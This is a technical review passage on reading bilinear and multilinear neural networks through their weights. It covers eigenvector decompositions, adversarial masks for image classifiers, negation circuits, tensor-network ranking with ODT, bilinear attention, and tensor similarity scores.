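If a handful of eigenvectors accounts for a model's behaviour, a person can look at all of them. *Weight-based Decomposition* tested a model with 300 eigenvectors for each digit by keeping only the ten strongest, counting positive and negative ones together. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on models with between 30 and 1,000 dimensions. The first few eigenvectors gave about the same accuracy at every size, and the paper reported a 0.01% drop in accuracy from keeping only a handful.

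The top eigenvectors also stayed much the same when training started from different random weights. Their average cosine similarity between models of the same size was 0.8 to 0.9, and it was higher for larger models. Similarity across sizes was lower, with the best matches between a 30-dimensional and a 300-dimensional model reaching only 0.5 to 0.6, although the matched eigenvectors still looked alike as images.

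The algebra doesn't guarantee this consistency. Pearce and colleagues find the eigenvectors after the first linear map, so the directions are at right angles in the space of the 512 numbers, but not necessarily in pixel space. Because of gauge freedom, one could stretch that map in one direction and undo the stretch in L and R, which would change the eigenvectors and eigenvalues without changing the classifier. Training evidently produces similar versions each time, at least for these small models.

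Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tested whether the eigenvectors stay similar when the layer itself is changed. They put a mild nonlinearity back into one branch, replacing each value z with (z − 0.01)/(1 + 0.5z) when z is positive and with the mirror image of this when z is negative. Then they computed eigenvectors from the weights as if the nonlinearity were absent. Over five runs, the most important ones had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of a true bilinear layer, and none fell below 0.5. Plotted as images, the eigenvectors again looked like digits and clothes.

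But the sum of squares is no longer exact for this layer, and that exactness is what made the eigenvectors worth computing. The altered branch levels off at 2 for large values, whereas a bilinear branch keeps growing, so the formula overstates the response to strong inputs. Similar eigenvectors still show that the two networks learned similar patterns.

### Seeing overfitting in the weights

When the digit models are trained without regularisation, their eigenvectors put large weights on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where almost no digit has ink. A model can use such pixels to memorise unusual training images. Pearce and colleagues could see these weights in pictures of the eigenvectors, whereas the test accuracy of 97.6% gives no obvious cause for concern.

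Adding random noise to the training images removed the stray pixels and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Accuracy rose to 98.1% at moderate noise levels and fell to 97.2% at the highest level, which heavily distorted the digits. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise between the layers as well raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Combining this noise with weight decay, which penalises large weights, gave the cleanest pictures and about the same accuracy as no regularisation, so one model can be much easier to read than another that scores equally well.

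Other standard techniques helped less. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, barely changed the eigenvectors. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the stray patches smoother but did not remove them. Large shifts also produced several copies of the same pattern in different places, which left more eigenvectors to look at.

Weight decay mainly shrinks the small eigenvalues, so a person has fewer eigenvectors to inspect. The effect of noise on that number is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it measures the effect over a range of settings. On that evidence, noise makes each eigenvector easier to read but increases the number a person has to inspect.

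### Attacks built from the weights

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by running the model many times. Pearce and colleagues calculated theirs from the eigenvectors without running the model.

Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding the top eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image would also raise other scores. The researchers therefore took a set of ten strong positive eigenvectors and computed its pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square, which gives one mask for each eigenvector. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set, so adding it to an image changes only one of the ten measurements.

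One test used a model trained with noise, which should have made it harder to fool. On average, masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 reduced accuracy significantly more than the same masks with their pixels randomly shuffled, and the model answered "3" more often. The masks did not look like a 3.

For a model trained without noise, they built a mask from the stray pixels at the edge of the image, using only pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This mask also caused errors. It is the more persuasive result, since it turns a flaw that they had noticed in the weights into a prediction about inputs unlike the training data, and the prediction proved correct. (Choosing the pixels did take some knowledge of the data, and so of course did measuring the accuracy.)

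### One-layer language models

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs scores for digits, so its inputs and outputs have obvious meanings. Those of a single-layer transformer are nearly as easy to interpret, because they are tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* used a single-layer transformer with a bilinear feed-forward layer and about 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

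The interaction matrix for each output token shows which pairs of input tokens make it more likely. Entries that pair a token with itself help predict the next word from the current word alone. When these entries were combined with the direct path from input to output, the most likely words after "girl" included "named", "who" and "nodded". Entries that pair different tokens show how the layer uses context. For opening quotation marks, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one attention head paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. This rule can be read from the model's weights without any text.

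Summarising all the pairs with eigenvectors was harder. At first, the eigenvectors for the word "swim" mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. Subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "sleep", gave eigenvectors specific to swimming. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water in which nobody swims, such as rain and puddles. The strongest positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which any verb might follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

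The researchers computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but they had to look at the stories that activated each one most to write these descriptions.

### The negation circuit

In deeper models, the input to a feed-forward layer mixes everything that earlier layers have computed, and its dimensions have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' inputs and outputs, using about 150 million tokens of text, and used the resulting dictionaries as their features. Given these features, the interactions between them can be computed from the weights alone.

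Their main example is a circuit in the fourth layer of a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. It produces two output features that are active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" and "sad" more likely. The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

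For the feature that favours positive words, the largest interactions pair input features for negation with input features that favour negative words. Neither kind has much effect by itself. If the story so far makes a negative word likely and the current word is "not", the product of the two features is large and the layer favours a positive word. This is an AND operation, and its eigenvalues are close to the pattern for x₁x₂, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the one with the positive eigenvalue.

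Pearce and colleagues used only these two eigenvectors to predict how active the output feature would be on real text. The correlation between their predictions and its true activity was 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. That is good for two directions out of 512, but a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation. They also say they cherry-picked the circuit, so the result shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are.

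### Are most features this simple?

Pearce and colleagues repeated the prediction in the TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. In each model, they tested all the output features at one layer, about two thirds of the way through, and counted only the inputs on which a feature was active. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features were above 0.75. The weakest correlations were generally for features that were never very active.

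This suggests that many features depend on only one or two patterns in the layer's input, even in moderately sized models. However, the result depends heavily on the dictionary. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. With two eigenvectors, the average correlation rose from 0.17 for the autoencoder trained the shortest to 0.59 for the one trained the longest. The dictionaries hardly differed by the usual measures, with reconstruction error falling only from 0.17 to 0.15.

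The layer's weights were the same in all five cases, so whether a feature looks simple depends partly on how it was found. Longer training may bring the dictionary closer to the directions that the model uses. The steady rise is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it. Reading a deep bilinear model this way also raises the same doubts about sparse autoencoders that made reading weights attractive.

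Later work has tried to make the dictionary easier to analyse. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each entry of the dictionary is a product of two linear measurements, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of pairs of activations instead of the activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the idea to language models and studies the shapes of the learned features from their weights. Individual entries differed between dictionaries, but the part of the input space they covered was stable. Training these dictionaries still requires recorded activations.

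### A maze-solving agent

Many vision networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) built a bilinear version by multiplying the outputs of two convolutions. At each position, this is an ordinary bilinear layer applied to a small patch, so its interaction matrix has eigenvectors, which they call eigenfilters.

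They trained game-playing agents with these layers and studied one that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. To get an output direction, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's activations, to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then split the probe's weights into channels and decomposed an earlier bilinear convolution along the strongest channel.

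Two eigenfilters together acted as a cheese detector. The positive one responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns in the maze, and the negative one cancelled much of the response to those other patterns. This accounts for only part of what the probe used, since the strongest channel explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights and it took 16 channels to reach 90%. Probes trained on the outputs of the bilinear convolutions inside the network's residual blocks had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of only 0 to 69. After each block had added its input back in, the scores were close to 100, so most of the information about the cheese evidently bypassed these convolutions.

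Oozeer and colleagues also deleted eigenfilters to see how many the agent needed. Each output channel in these layers is a single product (l·x)(r·x), whose interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (l·r + |l||r|)/2 and (l·r − |l||r|)/2. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel therefore does not change what the layer computes, and the agent performed as well as before when this was done in one layer or in all of them. With only one per channel, the agent still solved the maze but made some wrong moves.

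The agent's score for each action combines many products from the last bilinear layer, and its interaction matrix had many sizeable eigenvalues, one of them much larger than the rest. With only the top eigenvector kept for each action, the agent still solved nearly all the test mazes. But Oozeer and colleagues found the eigenvectors hard to interpret without data, and even the inputs that activated them most strongly usually didn't clarify what they meant.

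### Tasks made of products

Because a bilinear layer computes sums of products, its weights should be easiest to read when the task is also a sum of products. Nema, Sharma and colleagues tested such a case in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026). They divided the input into three parts and trained networks to compute x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃, two interactions that share x₂. They then checked which parts each hidden unit had large weights for.

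In the bilinear network, every unit served only one of the two interactions or had no function. Most units in a comparable ReLU network responded to all three parts. Because the bilinear network's units were separated this way, Nema and colleagues could remove nearly all of the first interaction by deleting the units that contributed most to it, and still keep over 90% of the performance on the other. When they tried this in the ReLU network, performance on both interactions fell together.

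They explain the separation by applying the equations of Saxe and colleagues to an interaction matrix written as a product of two trained matrices, Q = UVᵀ. Under these equations, the modes of Q grow without mixing, as they do in a linear network that starts from small weights. The derivation assumes that training directly reduces the squared difference between Q and the correct matrix, which is simpler than training on examples.

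Nema and colleagues also trained networks to add and multiply numbers modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 at 97. For each possible answer, they arranged the network's scores for all pairs of numbers in a table. For multiplication, about 25 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the bilinear network's tables. For addition, they used entropy to measure how evenly each table spread over the possible frequencies of repeating patterns. An exact addition table has an entropy of log 97, or about 4.6. The bilinear network reached about 3.5 and the ReLU network less than 2.

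Nema and colleagues take the low value as a sign that the ReLU network memorised a few frequencies. That conclusion seems too quick, because a single frequency can be enough to score the correct sum highest every time. The experiment with two interactions is better evidence, since it compares the weights with a known answer and then tests the difference by deleting units. They caution that the same separation may not appear in tasks with less clear algebraic structure, such as image recognition.

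## Can a stack of multilinear layers be read as one object?

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer show what the layer does with its own input. In a deeper model, that input comes from another bilinear layer and the output goes to a third, so someone who reads the layers one at a time still has to work out how they act together. The boundaries between layers may also not be good places to divide the model. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a deep network can often be flattened into a shallower one and vice versa, which makes depth an implementation choice.

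A single matrix W describes all the layers of a deep linear network, and a single tensor likewise describes a stack of bilinear layers. This tensor is far too large to write down, but one can still measure it and rank its parts by working with the small tensors that generate it.

### How the degree grows

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁², and the second computes h₁h₂. The output is x₁³x₂, which has degree 4. Each further layer doubles the maximum degree, so l layers compute polynomials of degree up to 2ˡ, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten.

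The tensor for a whole stack of l layers needs one index for the output and 2ˡ indices for the copies of the input. In a small model with three layers and ten numbers at every stage, one of them the constant 1, the full tensor has 10 × 10⁸ entries, or one billion. Many of these are repeats, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, but the model's ten output polynomials still have 243,100 separate coefficients in total. The three layers' tensors, each 10 × 10 × 10, determine all of these values with 3,000 entries.

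The small tensors form a tree. The third layer is the root, and its two input slots receive the outputs of two copies of the second layer. Each of those copies has two slots for copies of the first layer, and the four copies of the first layer take eight copies of x as input. The copies of a layer are identical, so a computer needs to store each layer only once. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas the number of entries in the full tensor grows exponentially with the degree. The tree is only a tool for analysis. To run the model, a computer evaluates each layer once, from first to last, as in any other network.

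Dooms and colleagues analyse such trees in trained models. Their main example is a three-layer model that classifies 32 × 32 pixel photographs of house numbers into ten digits. Its full tensor has about 10²⁵ entries.

Tensor networks have another use in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) describes how to reshape an ordinary network's weight matrices into higher-order tensors and approximate each with a network of smaller tensors, often to save memory. The nonlinear functions between the matrices remain, so no fixed tensor represents the whole model.

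### Why each layer's own ranking misleads

If we apply the singular value decomposition to each layer separately and keep the strongest directions, we may keep some that hardly affect the output.

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and the second computes 0.001h₁² + h₂². Decomposing the first layer gives h₁ a strength of 10 and h₂ a strength of 1, so h₁ looks ten times as important. In the second layer, h₁ has a strength of 0.001 and h₂ has a strength of 1, so h₁ looks a thousandth as important. Substituting the first layer into the second gives 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. The path through h₁ is therefore a tenth as strong as the path through h₂, which neither layer shows by itself.

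Gauge freedom also makes the strengths inside a single layer arbitrary. One can replace the first layer's D with MD, and the second layer's L and R with LM⁻¹ and RM⁻¹, without changing the tensor of the whole stack. With a suitable M, h₁ could have a strength of a million in the first layer. (This freedom exists only on the connections between layers. Inside a bilinear layer, where the model multiplies two vectors entry by entry, an arbitrary M would change the products.)

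### Ranking directions by their effect on the output

Dooms and colleagues use the gauge freedom to choose good coordinates for every connection. Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), adapts the hierarchical singular value decomposition, an existing method for trees of tensors. The model has an embedding matrix below the bilinear layers and an unembedding matrix above them. The algorithm assumes that each layer's tensor is symmetric in its two inputs.

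The algorithm orthogonalises the model one layer at a time, starting from the input. Any embedding matrix E with no more rows than columns can be factored as E = RQ, where the rows of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the remainder R is a small square matrix. The algorithm replaces E with Q and multiplies R into both input slots of the first bilinear layer. It then flattens that layer into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs, factors this matrix in the same way, and multiplies the new remainder into the second layer. It multiplies the last remainder into the unembedding matrix.

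None of this changes the function. In the example above, the first layer becomes (x₁², x₂²) and its factor of 10 moves up into both inputs of the second layer, where the coefficient 0.001 becomes 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1. Once all the scale has moved to the top of the model, the layers below the final unembedding matrix preserve lengths, so the norm of the full tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the norm of that matrix.

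**The directions can be ranked from the output downwards.** If the tree were cut at one copy of a connection, the full tensor could be flattened into an enormous matrix, with the cut connection's index on one side and all the other indices on the other. Its singular vectors on the connection's side would be directions on the connection, and the singular values would measure how much of the whole tensor passes through each.

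Nobody has to build the enormous matrix, because its Gram matrix, the table of inner products between its rows, contains the same information and is only as wide as the connection. For the connection just below the unembedding matrix U, the Gram matrix is G = UᵀU. For the connection below that, it is

G′_jk = Σ_abl F_ajl G_ab F_bkl,

where F is the orthogonalised layer in between. The indices j and k belong to the slot that was cut. The sum over l takes care of the other slot, and it is this simple because everything below that slot is orthonormal and contributes only an identity matrix. Repeating the step gives a Gram matrix for every connection down to the input. All the copies of a connection have the same one, by symmetry, so a single calculation per layer is enough.

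The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix are the ranked directions, and the square roots of the eigenvalues are their strengths. In the example, the Gram matrix has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so the strengths are 0.1 and 1, which match the coefficients in 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴.

The last step, **truncation**, drops the weakest directions on every connection and merges the change into the neighbouring layers, which makes them smaller. In the example, dropping the weaker direction leaves x₂⁴ and changes the tensor by about 10% of its norm.

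With L layers, the tree has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections, counting every copy, or 15 for three layers. If the directions dropped at each connection in the three-layer tree account for at most a fraction ε²/15 of the total squared strength there, the whole tensor is guaranteed to change by at most a fraction ε of its norm. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% therefore means dropping no more than about 0.07% of the squared strength at each connection. This limit shrinks with depth because a direction dropped near the input disappears from every copy at once.

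The guarantee applies to the tensor, but a small change in the tensor can cause a large change in the output. For an input of length r, the output can change by up to r⁸ times the error in an eighth-order tensor. If r is 3, that factor is 6,561, compared with 9 for a single bilinear layer. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the model's loss to future work, so a truncated model has to be tested on data to see whether it still works.

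The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width. Its memory use grows with the cube of the width, because orthogonalising a layer means writing out that layer's third-order tensor. In practice, memory is the tighter limit. The tensor has about 17 million entries at a width of 256, which is manageable, but it would have about 69 billion at a width of 4,096.

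### Measuring a tensor without building it

Gram matrices can also be computed from the input upwards. This gives the inner product of two whole tensors, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the inner product of a tensor with itself is its squared norm. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the recursion for two models A and B with the same number of bilinear layers. It starts with G equal to the identity matrix and updates it once per layer:

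G_new = ½ D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ.

At each stage, G holds the inner products between the tensors that produce A's hidden values and those that produce B's. The first term in the square brackets matches left weights with left and right with right, and the second matches left with right. Averaging the two has the same effect as symmetrising the layer. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries of G is the inner product of the two full tensors. (The printed formula omits the ½. This makes no difference if one goes on to divide by the norms, but it gives the wrong value for a norm.)

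For the small model with ten numbers at every stage, three rounds of this replace a sum over a billion entries. The method multiplies only matrices, so unlike orthogonalisation, it doesn't require writing out any layer's tensor.

We can check the recursion by hand on the product x₁x₂. Here L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1, so the recursion gives ½(1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = ½. This matches the interaction matrix of x₁x₂, which has two entries of ½ whose squares add up to ½. If a second layer squares x₁x₂, the next round gives ½(¼ + ¼) = ¼, the squared norm of the tensor for (x₁x₂)².

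But a different stack can compute the same function by squaring each input first and then multiplying x₁² by x₂². For this stack, the recursion gives ½ instead of ¼. The results differ because the recursion symmetrises each layer separately instead of averaging over every order of the four inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that averaging over all orders would destroy the tree structure and require the full tensor. The recursion removes the arbitrary choice of M on each connection, but its result still depends on how the layers group their inputs. The ranking in ODT also depends on this grouping, because it uses the same tree. This dependence becomes a practical concern when the inner product of two models is divided by their norms to score how similar they are.

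### A three-layer classifier of house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tried ODT on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale, added random noise during training and used a width of 256. Networks usually divide each activation vector by its own length, which is not a polynomial operation. These models divided by one average length instead. After training, that average is constant and can be multiplied into the weights, so the model's output scores are exactly polynomials in its input.

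They also trained networks with ReLU layers for comparison:

| Bilinear or ReLU layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, test accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU, test accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%, so the task requires products of pixels or some other nonlinearity. The bilinear models were about two percentage points behind at each depth.

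Dropping about 70% of the directions on the connections in the three-layer model did not reduce accuracy, and dropping about 90% reduced it only slightly. The error measure used in training even improved slightly at around 90%. Dooms and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the weakest directions contain accidental correlations from the training data, and that removing only some of these makes the model worse while removing all of them helps.

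Ranking by effect on the output made a large difference. The table below gives the effective number of directions on each connection, a measure in which weak directions count for less than strong ones:

| Connection | Each layer decomposed alone | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

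The layers look simple only when one takes the rest of the model into account, not when each is judged by its own weights. The ODT figures are low partly because the constant 1 is by far the strongest direction. Without it, the effective number is about 14 on every connection, still a small fraction of 256.

A layer can also use the constant to pass on a hidden value with some weight, by multiplying the two. In the first two layers, such products made up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices, so these layers mostly form weighted sums. Nearly all the multiplication between hidden values happens in the third layer.

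Because the network's first two layers are nearly linear, it behaves much like a single bilinear layer applied to a transformed image. This makes it easy to read, but also a weak test of whether deep models can be read, since single bilinear layers were already readable. The accuracies are consistent with this, as going from one layer to three adds only 1.6 percentage points. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain more complicated interactions across layers, which will be harder to interpret.

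The 90% figure also depends on the pixel units. If we divided every pixel value by ten, the same classifier would need linear coefficients ten times as large and eighth-degree coefficients 100 million times as large. The constant would then account for a smaller share of the norm, although the model's answers would be the same. Changing units also affects the singular vectors of a linear model, but the effect is much stronger for a high-degree polynomial.

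### From the last layer back to the pixels

Because the first two layers were nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could find eigenvectors for each digit in the third layer, as one does for a single bilinear layer, and trace them back to the pixels through the linear part of the other two. The strongest positive eigenvector often looked like a typical example of the digit, and the second often showed its most prominent stroke. The negative ones tended to show strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as a stroke closing the top part of the 5, which would make it resemble a 9.

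One test image was a 3 that looked almost like a 9. The feature that contributed most was one for the digit 9, but many weaker negative features lowered the score for 9, and the model classified the image as a 3 by a small margin. Someone looking only at the strongest features would have expected the wrong answer, so explaining this decision also requires adding up many small contributions.

The pictures are also less exact than the tensor they come from, because tracing the eigenvectors back linearly leaves out whatever the first two layers multiply together. Those products are a small part of this model but could be a large part of another.

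### Attention as a product

A transformer's attention layers use softmax, which is not a polynomial. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs replaces the softmax pattern with the product of two simpler ones. Let X be a matrix with one row for each position in the text. Bilinear attention computes

[(XQ₁K₁ᵀXᵀ) ⊙ (XQ₂K₂ᵀXᵀ)] XV,

where Q₁, K₁, Q₂, K₂ and V are weight matrices. Each of the two factors in round brackets is a table of scores for every pair of positions. Multiplying the tables entry by entry gives the attention pattern, which determines how much of each row of XV goes to each position.

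To find the degree, look at what position i receives from position j:

(xᵢᵀQ₁K₁ᵀxⱼ)(xᵢᵀQ₂K₂ᵀxⱼ) Vᵀxⱼ.

The vector xᵢ appears twice and xⱼ three times, so the output has degree five. Two other standard parts of attention, the causal mask and rotary position embedding, leave the degree unchanged. The mask sets the scores for later positions to zero, and the embedding rotates the vectors being compared by angles that depend only on their positions.

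Elhage and colleagues had to freeze the attention patterns. Bilinear attention avoids this because its patterns are polynomials in the input and so belong to the fixed tensor. They are less intuitive than softmax patterns, though, because each weight is a product of two scores and can be negative and of any size. Scores of 2 and 3 give a weight of 6, and so do scores of −2 and −3.

Bilinear attention is also less expressive than softmax attention. The rank of its pattern, meaning the number of channels with nonzero strength, is at most d², where d is the dimension of the attention head, while a softmax pattern has no such limit. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained has d = 32, so its limit is 1,024. This has no effect on a model that reads 512 tokens at a time, but the limit could matter for long texts and small heads.

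The degree grows much faster when the stack includes attention. One attention layer followed by one bilinear feed-forward layer gives degree 10. Two such blocks give degree 100, and twelve give a trillion. Riggs notes that one can't analyse such a model by splitting it into its polynomial terms, because their number grows exponentially. The tree makes it unnecessary to list them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues computed inner products for a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters, whose attention layers together give degree 25. There is less evidence for the ranking of directions, which Dooms and colleagues tested only on small stacks of bilinear layers.

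Some models only partly fit the algebra. Riggs also normalised the queries and keys (the vectors that the Q and K matrices produce). Normalisation is not a polynomial, so a small part of each of his models falls outside the tensor network.

### Right angles and dense links

Like singular vectors, the directions that ODT returns are perpendicular, whether or not the model's features are. Suppose a connection carries two numbers, and the next layer uses three features of equal strength that point 120° apart. The Gram matrix is then a multiple of the identity, so every direction has the same strength and ODT can return any perpendicular pair. No such pair can match more than one of the three features.

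The ranking also does not optimize for sparse links between directions. If a layer reads 26 directions and writes 26, about a tenth of the house-number model's width, each output can depend on 351 pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, for a total of 9,126 possible interactions. In the house-number model, most interactions in the first two layers were close to zero, but the third layer was denser. The algorithm did not optimize for sparsity in any of these layers. It chooses directions by strength, which normally leaves no freedom to rotate them into a form with fewer links.

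Gauderis and colleagues describe the general trade-off in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. Splitting a model into simpler parts shortens the description of each part but lengthens the description of how the parts connect. They suggest searching for the split that minimises the total, and consider tensor networks promising for this, though they call the results so far early. Dropping weak directions clearly shortens the total, since it removes both parts and the links between them. Shortening it further may require directions that each interact with only a few others but are no longer at right angles, so they can't be ranked as simply.

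## When do two sets of weights compute the same function?

Anyone who simplifies a trained model, or trains it further, will want to know whether it still computes the same function. For multilinear models, one can check this by comparing the symmetrised tensors of the old and new versions. Comparing the weights number by number isn't reliable, because very different weights can compute the same function, and comparing outputs only tests the inputs one tries.

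### How different weights give one function

A hidden unit of a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, l·x and r·x, and adds the product times a vector d to the output. The vectors l and r are the unit's rows in L and R, and d is its column in D. Several changes to these weights leave the output the same. We can reorder the hidden units, as long as L, R and D all use the new order, or multiply l by 2 and r by 5 and divide d by 10. Since (l·x)(r·x) = (r·x)(l·x), we can also swap l and r in any unit without changing the other units. In a layer with 256 hidden units, the swaps alone give 2²⁵⁶ ways to write the same function.

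SwiGLU layers have fewer of these symmetries. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out that with a nonlinearity on one branch, swapping the two branches changes the function, and moving a scale factor from one to the other usually does too. Reordering the units still preserves the function, and so does rescaling the branch without the nonlinearity if the output matrix undoes the change, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows.

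Suppose a layer with a single hidden unit computes x₁x₂ using l = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and d = 1. Swapping l and r gives a layer that still computes x₁x₂, but if we list each layer's five weights in a row, the cosine similarity between the two lists is only ⅓. Flipping the signs of l and d in the original layer also leaves the function unchanged, and the cosine similarity with the original weights is then −⅓.

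Other changes replace the units. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², so a layer can compute this function either by squaring the two inputs and adding the results, or by squaring their sum and difference and adding half of each result. In a stack of layers, the weights connecting one layer to the next can also change together without changing the function, which is called gauge freedom.

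### Why the symmetrised tensor identifies the function

Multiplying the weights out into a tensor removes the effects of reordering and rescaling, because they cancel in the sum over hidden units. Symmetrising the tensor removes the effect of swaps. The remaining question is whether two different symmetric tensors can compute the same function.

A classical result called polarisation rules this out. It establishes that symmetric tensors of order n correspond one to one with homogeneous polynomials of degree n, meaning polynomials whose terms all have degree exactly n. (The order here counts only the input indices. A model with several outputs has one such tensor for each.)

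To get the polynomial from the tensor, we put x into every slot. To go back, we divide each coefficient equally among the matching entries. The polynomial 6x₁²x₂, for instance, has an entry of 2 at each of the positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). For degree two, we can also recover the tensor from values of the function. If f(x) = xᵀQx and Q is symmetric, then

xᵀQy = (f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y))/2.

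With f = x₁x₂, x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), this gives (1 − 0 − 0)/2 = ½, the off-diagonal entry of Q. The appended 1 extends the correspondence to polynomials with lower-degree terms, since a term such as 3x₁ in a quadratic model becomes 3 · 1 · x₁.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that two single-layer multilinear models compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. For example, the two ways of computing x₁² + x₂² both have the identity matrix as their symmetrised tensor.

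A multilinear model computes a polynomial, and two polynomials that agree throughout even a small ball of inputs agree everywhere. Adding a backdoor to the model therefore changes its outputs, at least slightly, on almost every input without the trigger.

### A similarity score for whole models

Two models are rarely identical, so a score for how close they are is more useful than a yes or no. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define the tensor similarity of two models with symmetrised tensors A and B as

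sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is their inner product and ‖A‖ is the norm of A. This is the cosine similarity of the two tensors, so it lies between −1 and 1. For x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁², the inner product is ½ and the squared norms are ½ and 3/2, which gives a similarity of about 0.58.

The similarity equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. This follows from polarisation and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that two tensors have a cosine of 1 only when one is a positive multiple of the other. Ignoring a positive factor is reasonable for a classifier, because doubling all its scores doesn't change which is highest, though it makes the probabilities more extreme. A score such as 0.9 has no equally simple interpretation, and it doesn't limit how much two models can differ on a particular input.

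For a stack of layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the inner products with the Gram recursion, which symmetrises each layer separately. As a result, two stacks that compute the same function can score less than 1, although a score of 1 still means that the functions are the same up to a positive factor.

The score can even be 0, as it is for the two stacks mentioned earlier that compute x₁²x₂², one by squaring a product and the other by multiplying two squares. The first layer of one stack computes x₁x₂, while the first layer of the other computes x₁² and x₂². The tensor for x₁x₂ shares no nonzero entries with those for x₁² and x₂², so the recursion produces zeros from the first step. Restricting the method to models of the same form doesn't exclude this case, because both are two-layer bilinear stacks. Successive checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run are unlikely to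 differ like this, but independently trained models might.

### What the score has to do with outputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also give a version of the score that equals the similarity of two models' outputs on random inputs. Each input number comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For two quadratic functions f and g with interaction matrices A and B, the average of f(x)g(x) over such inputs is

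2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) tr(B),

where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries.

The formula comes from a theorem of Isserlis. To average a product of Gaussian numbers, one goes through all the ways to pair them up and counts the pairings in which both members of every pair are the same variable. The product f(x)g(x) contains four copies of x, two multiplied by A and two by B. There are three ways to pair four things. Two of them join each copy from A to a copy from B, and each of these contributes ⟨A, B⟩. The remaining one pairs A's copies with each other and B's with each other, which contributes the product of the traces. For higher degrees there are more pairings, but they work the same way. (The formula assumes that there is no appended 1, since a constant isn't Gaussian.)

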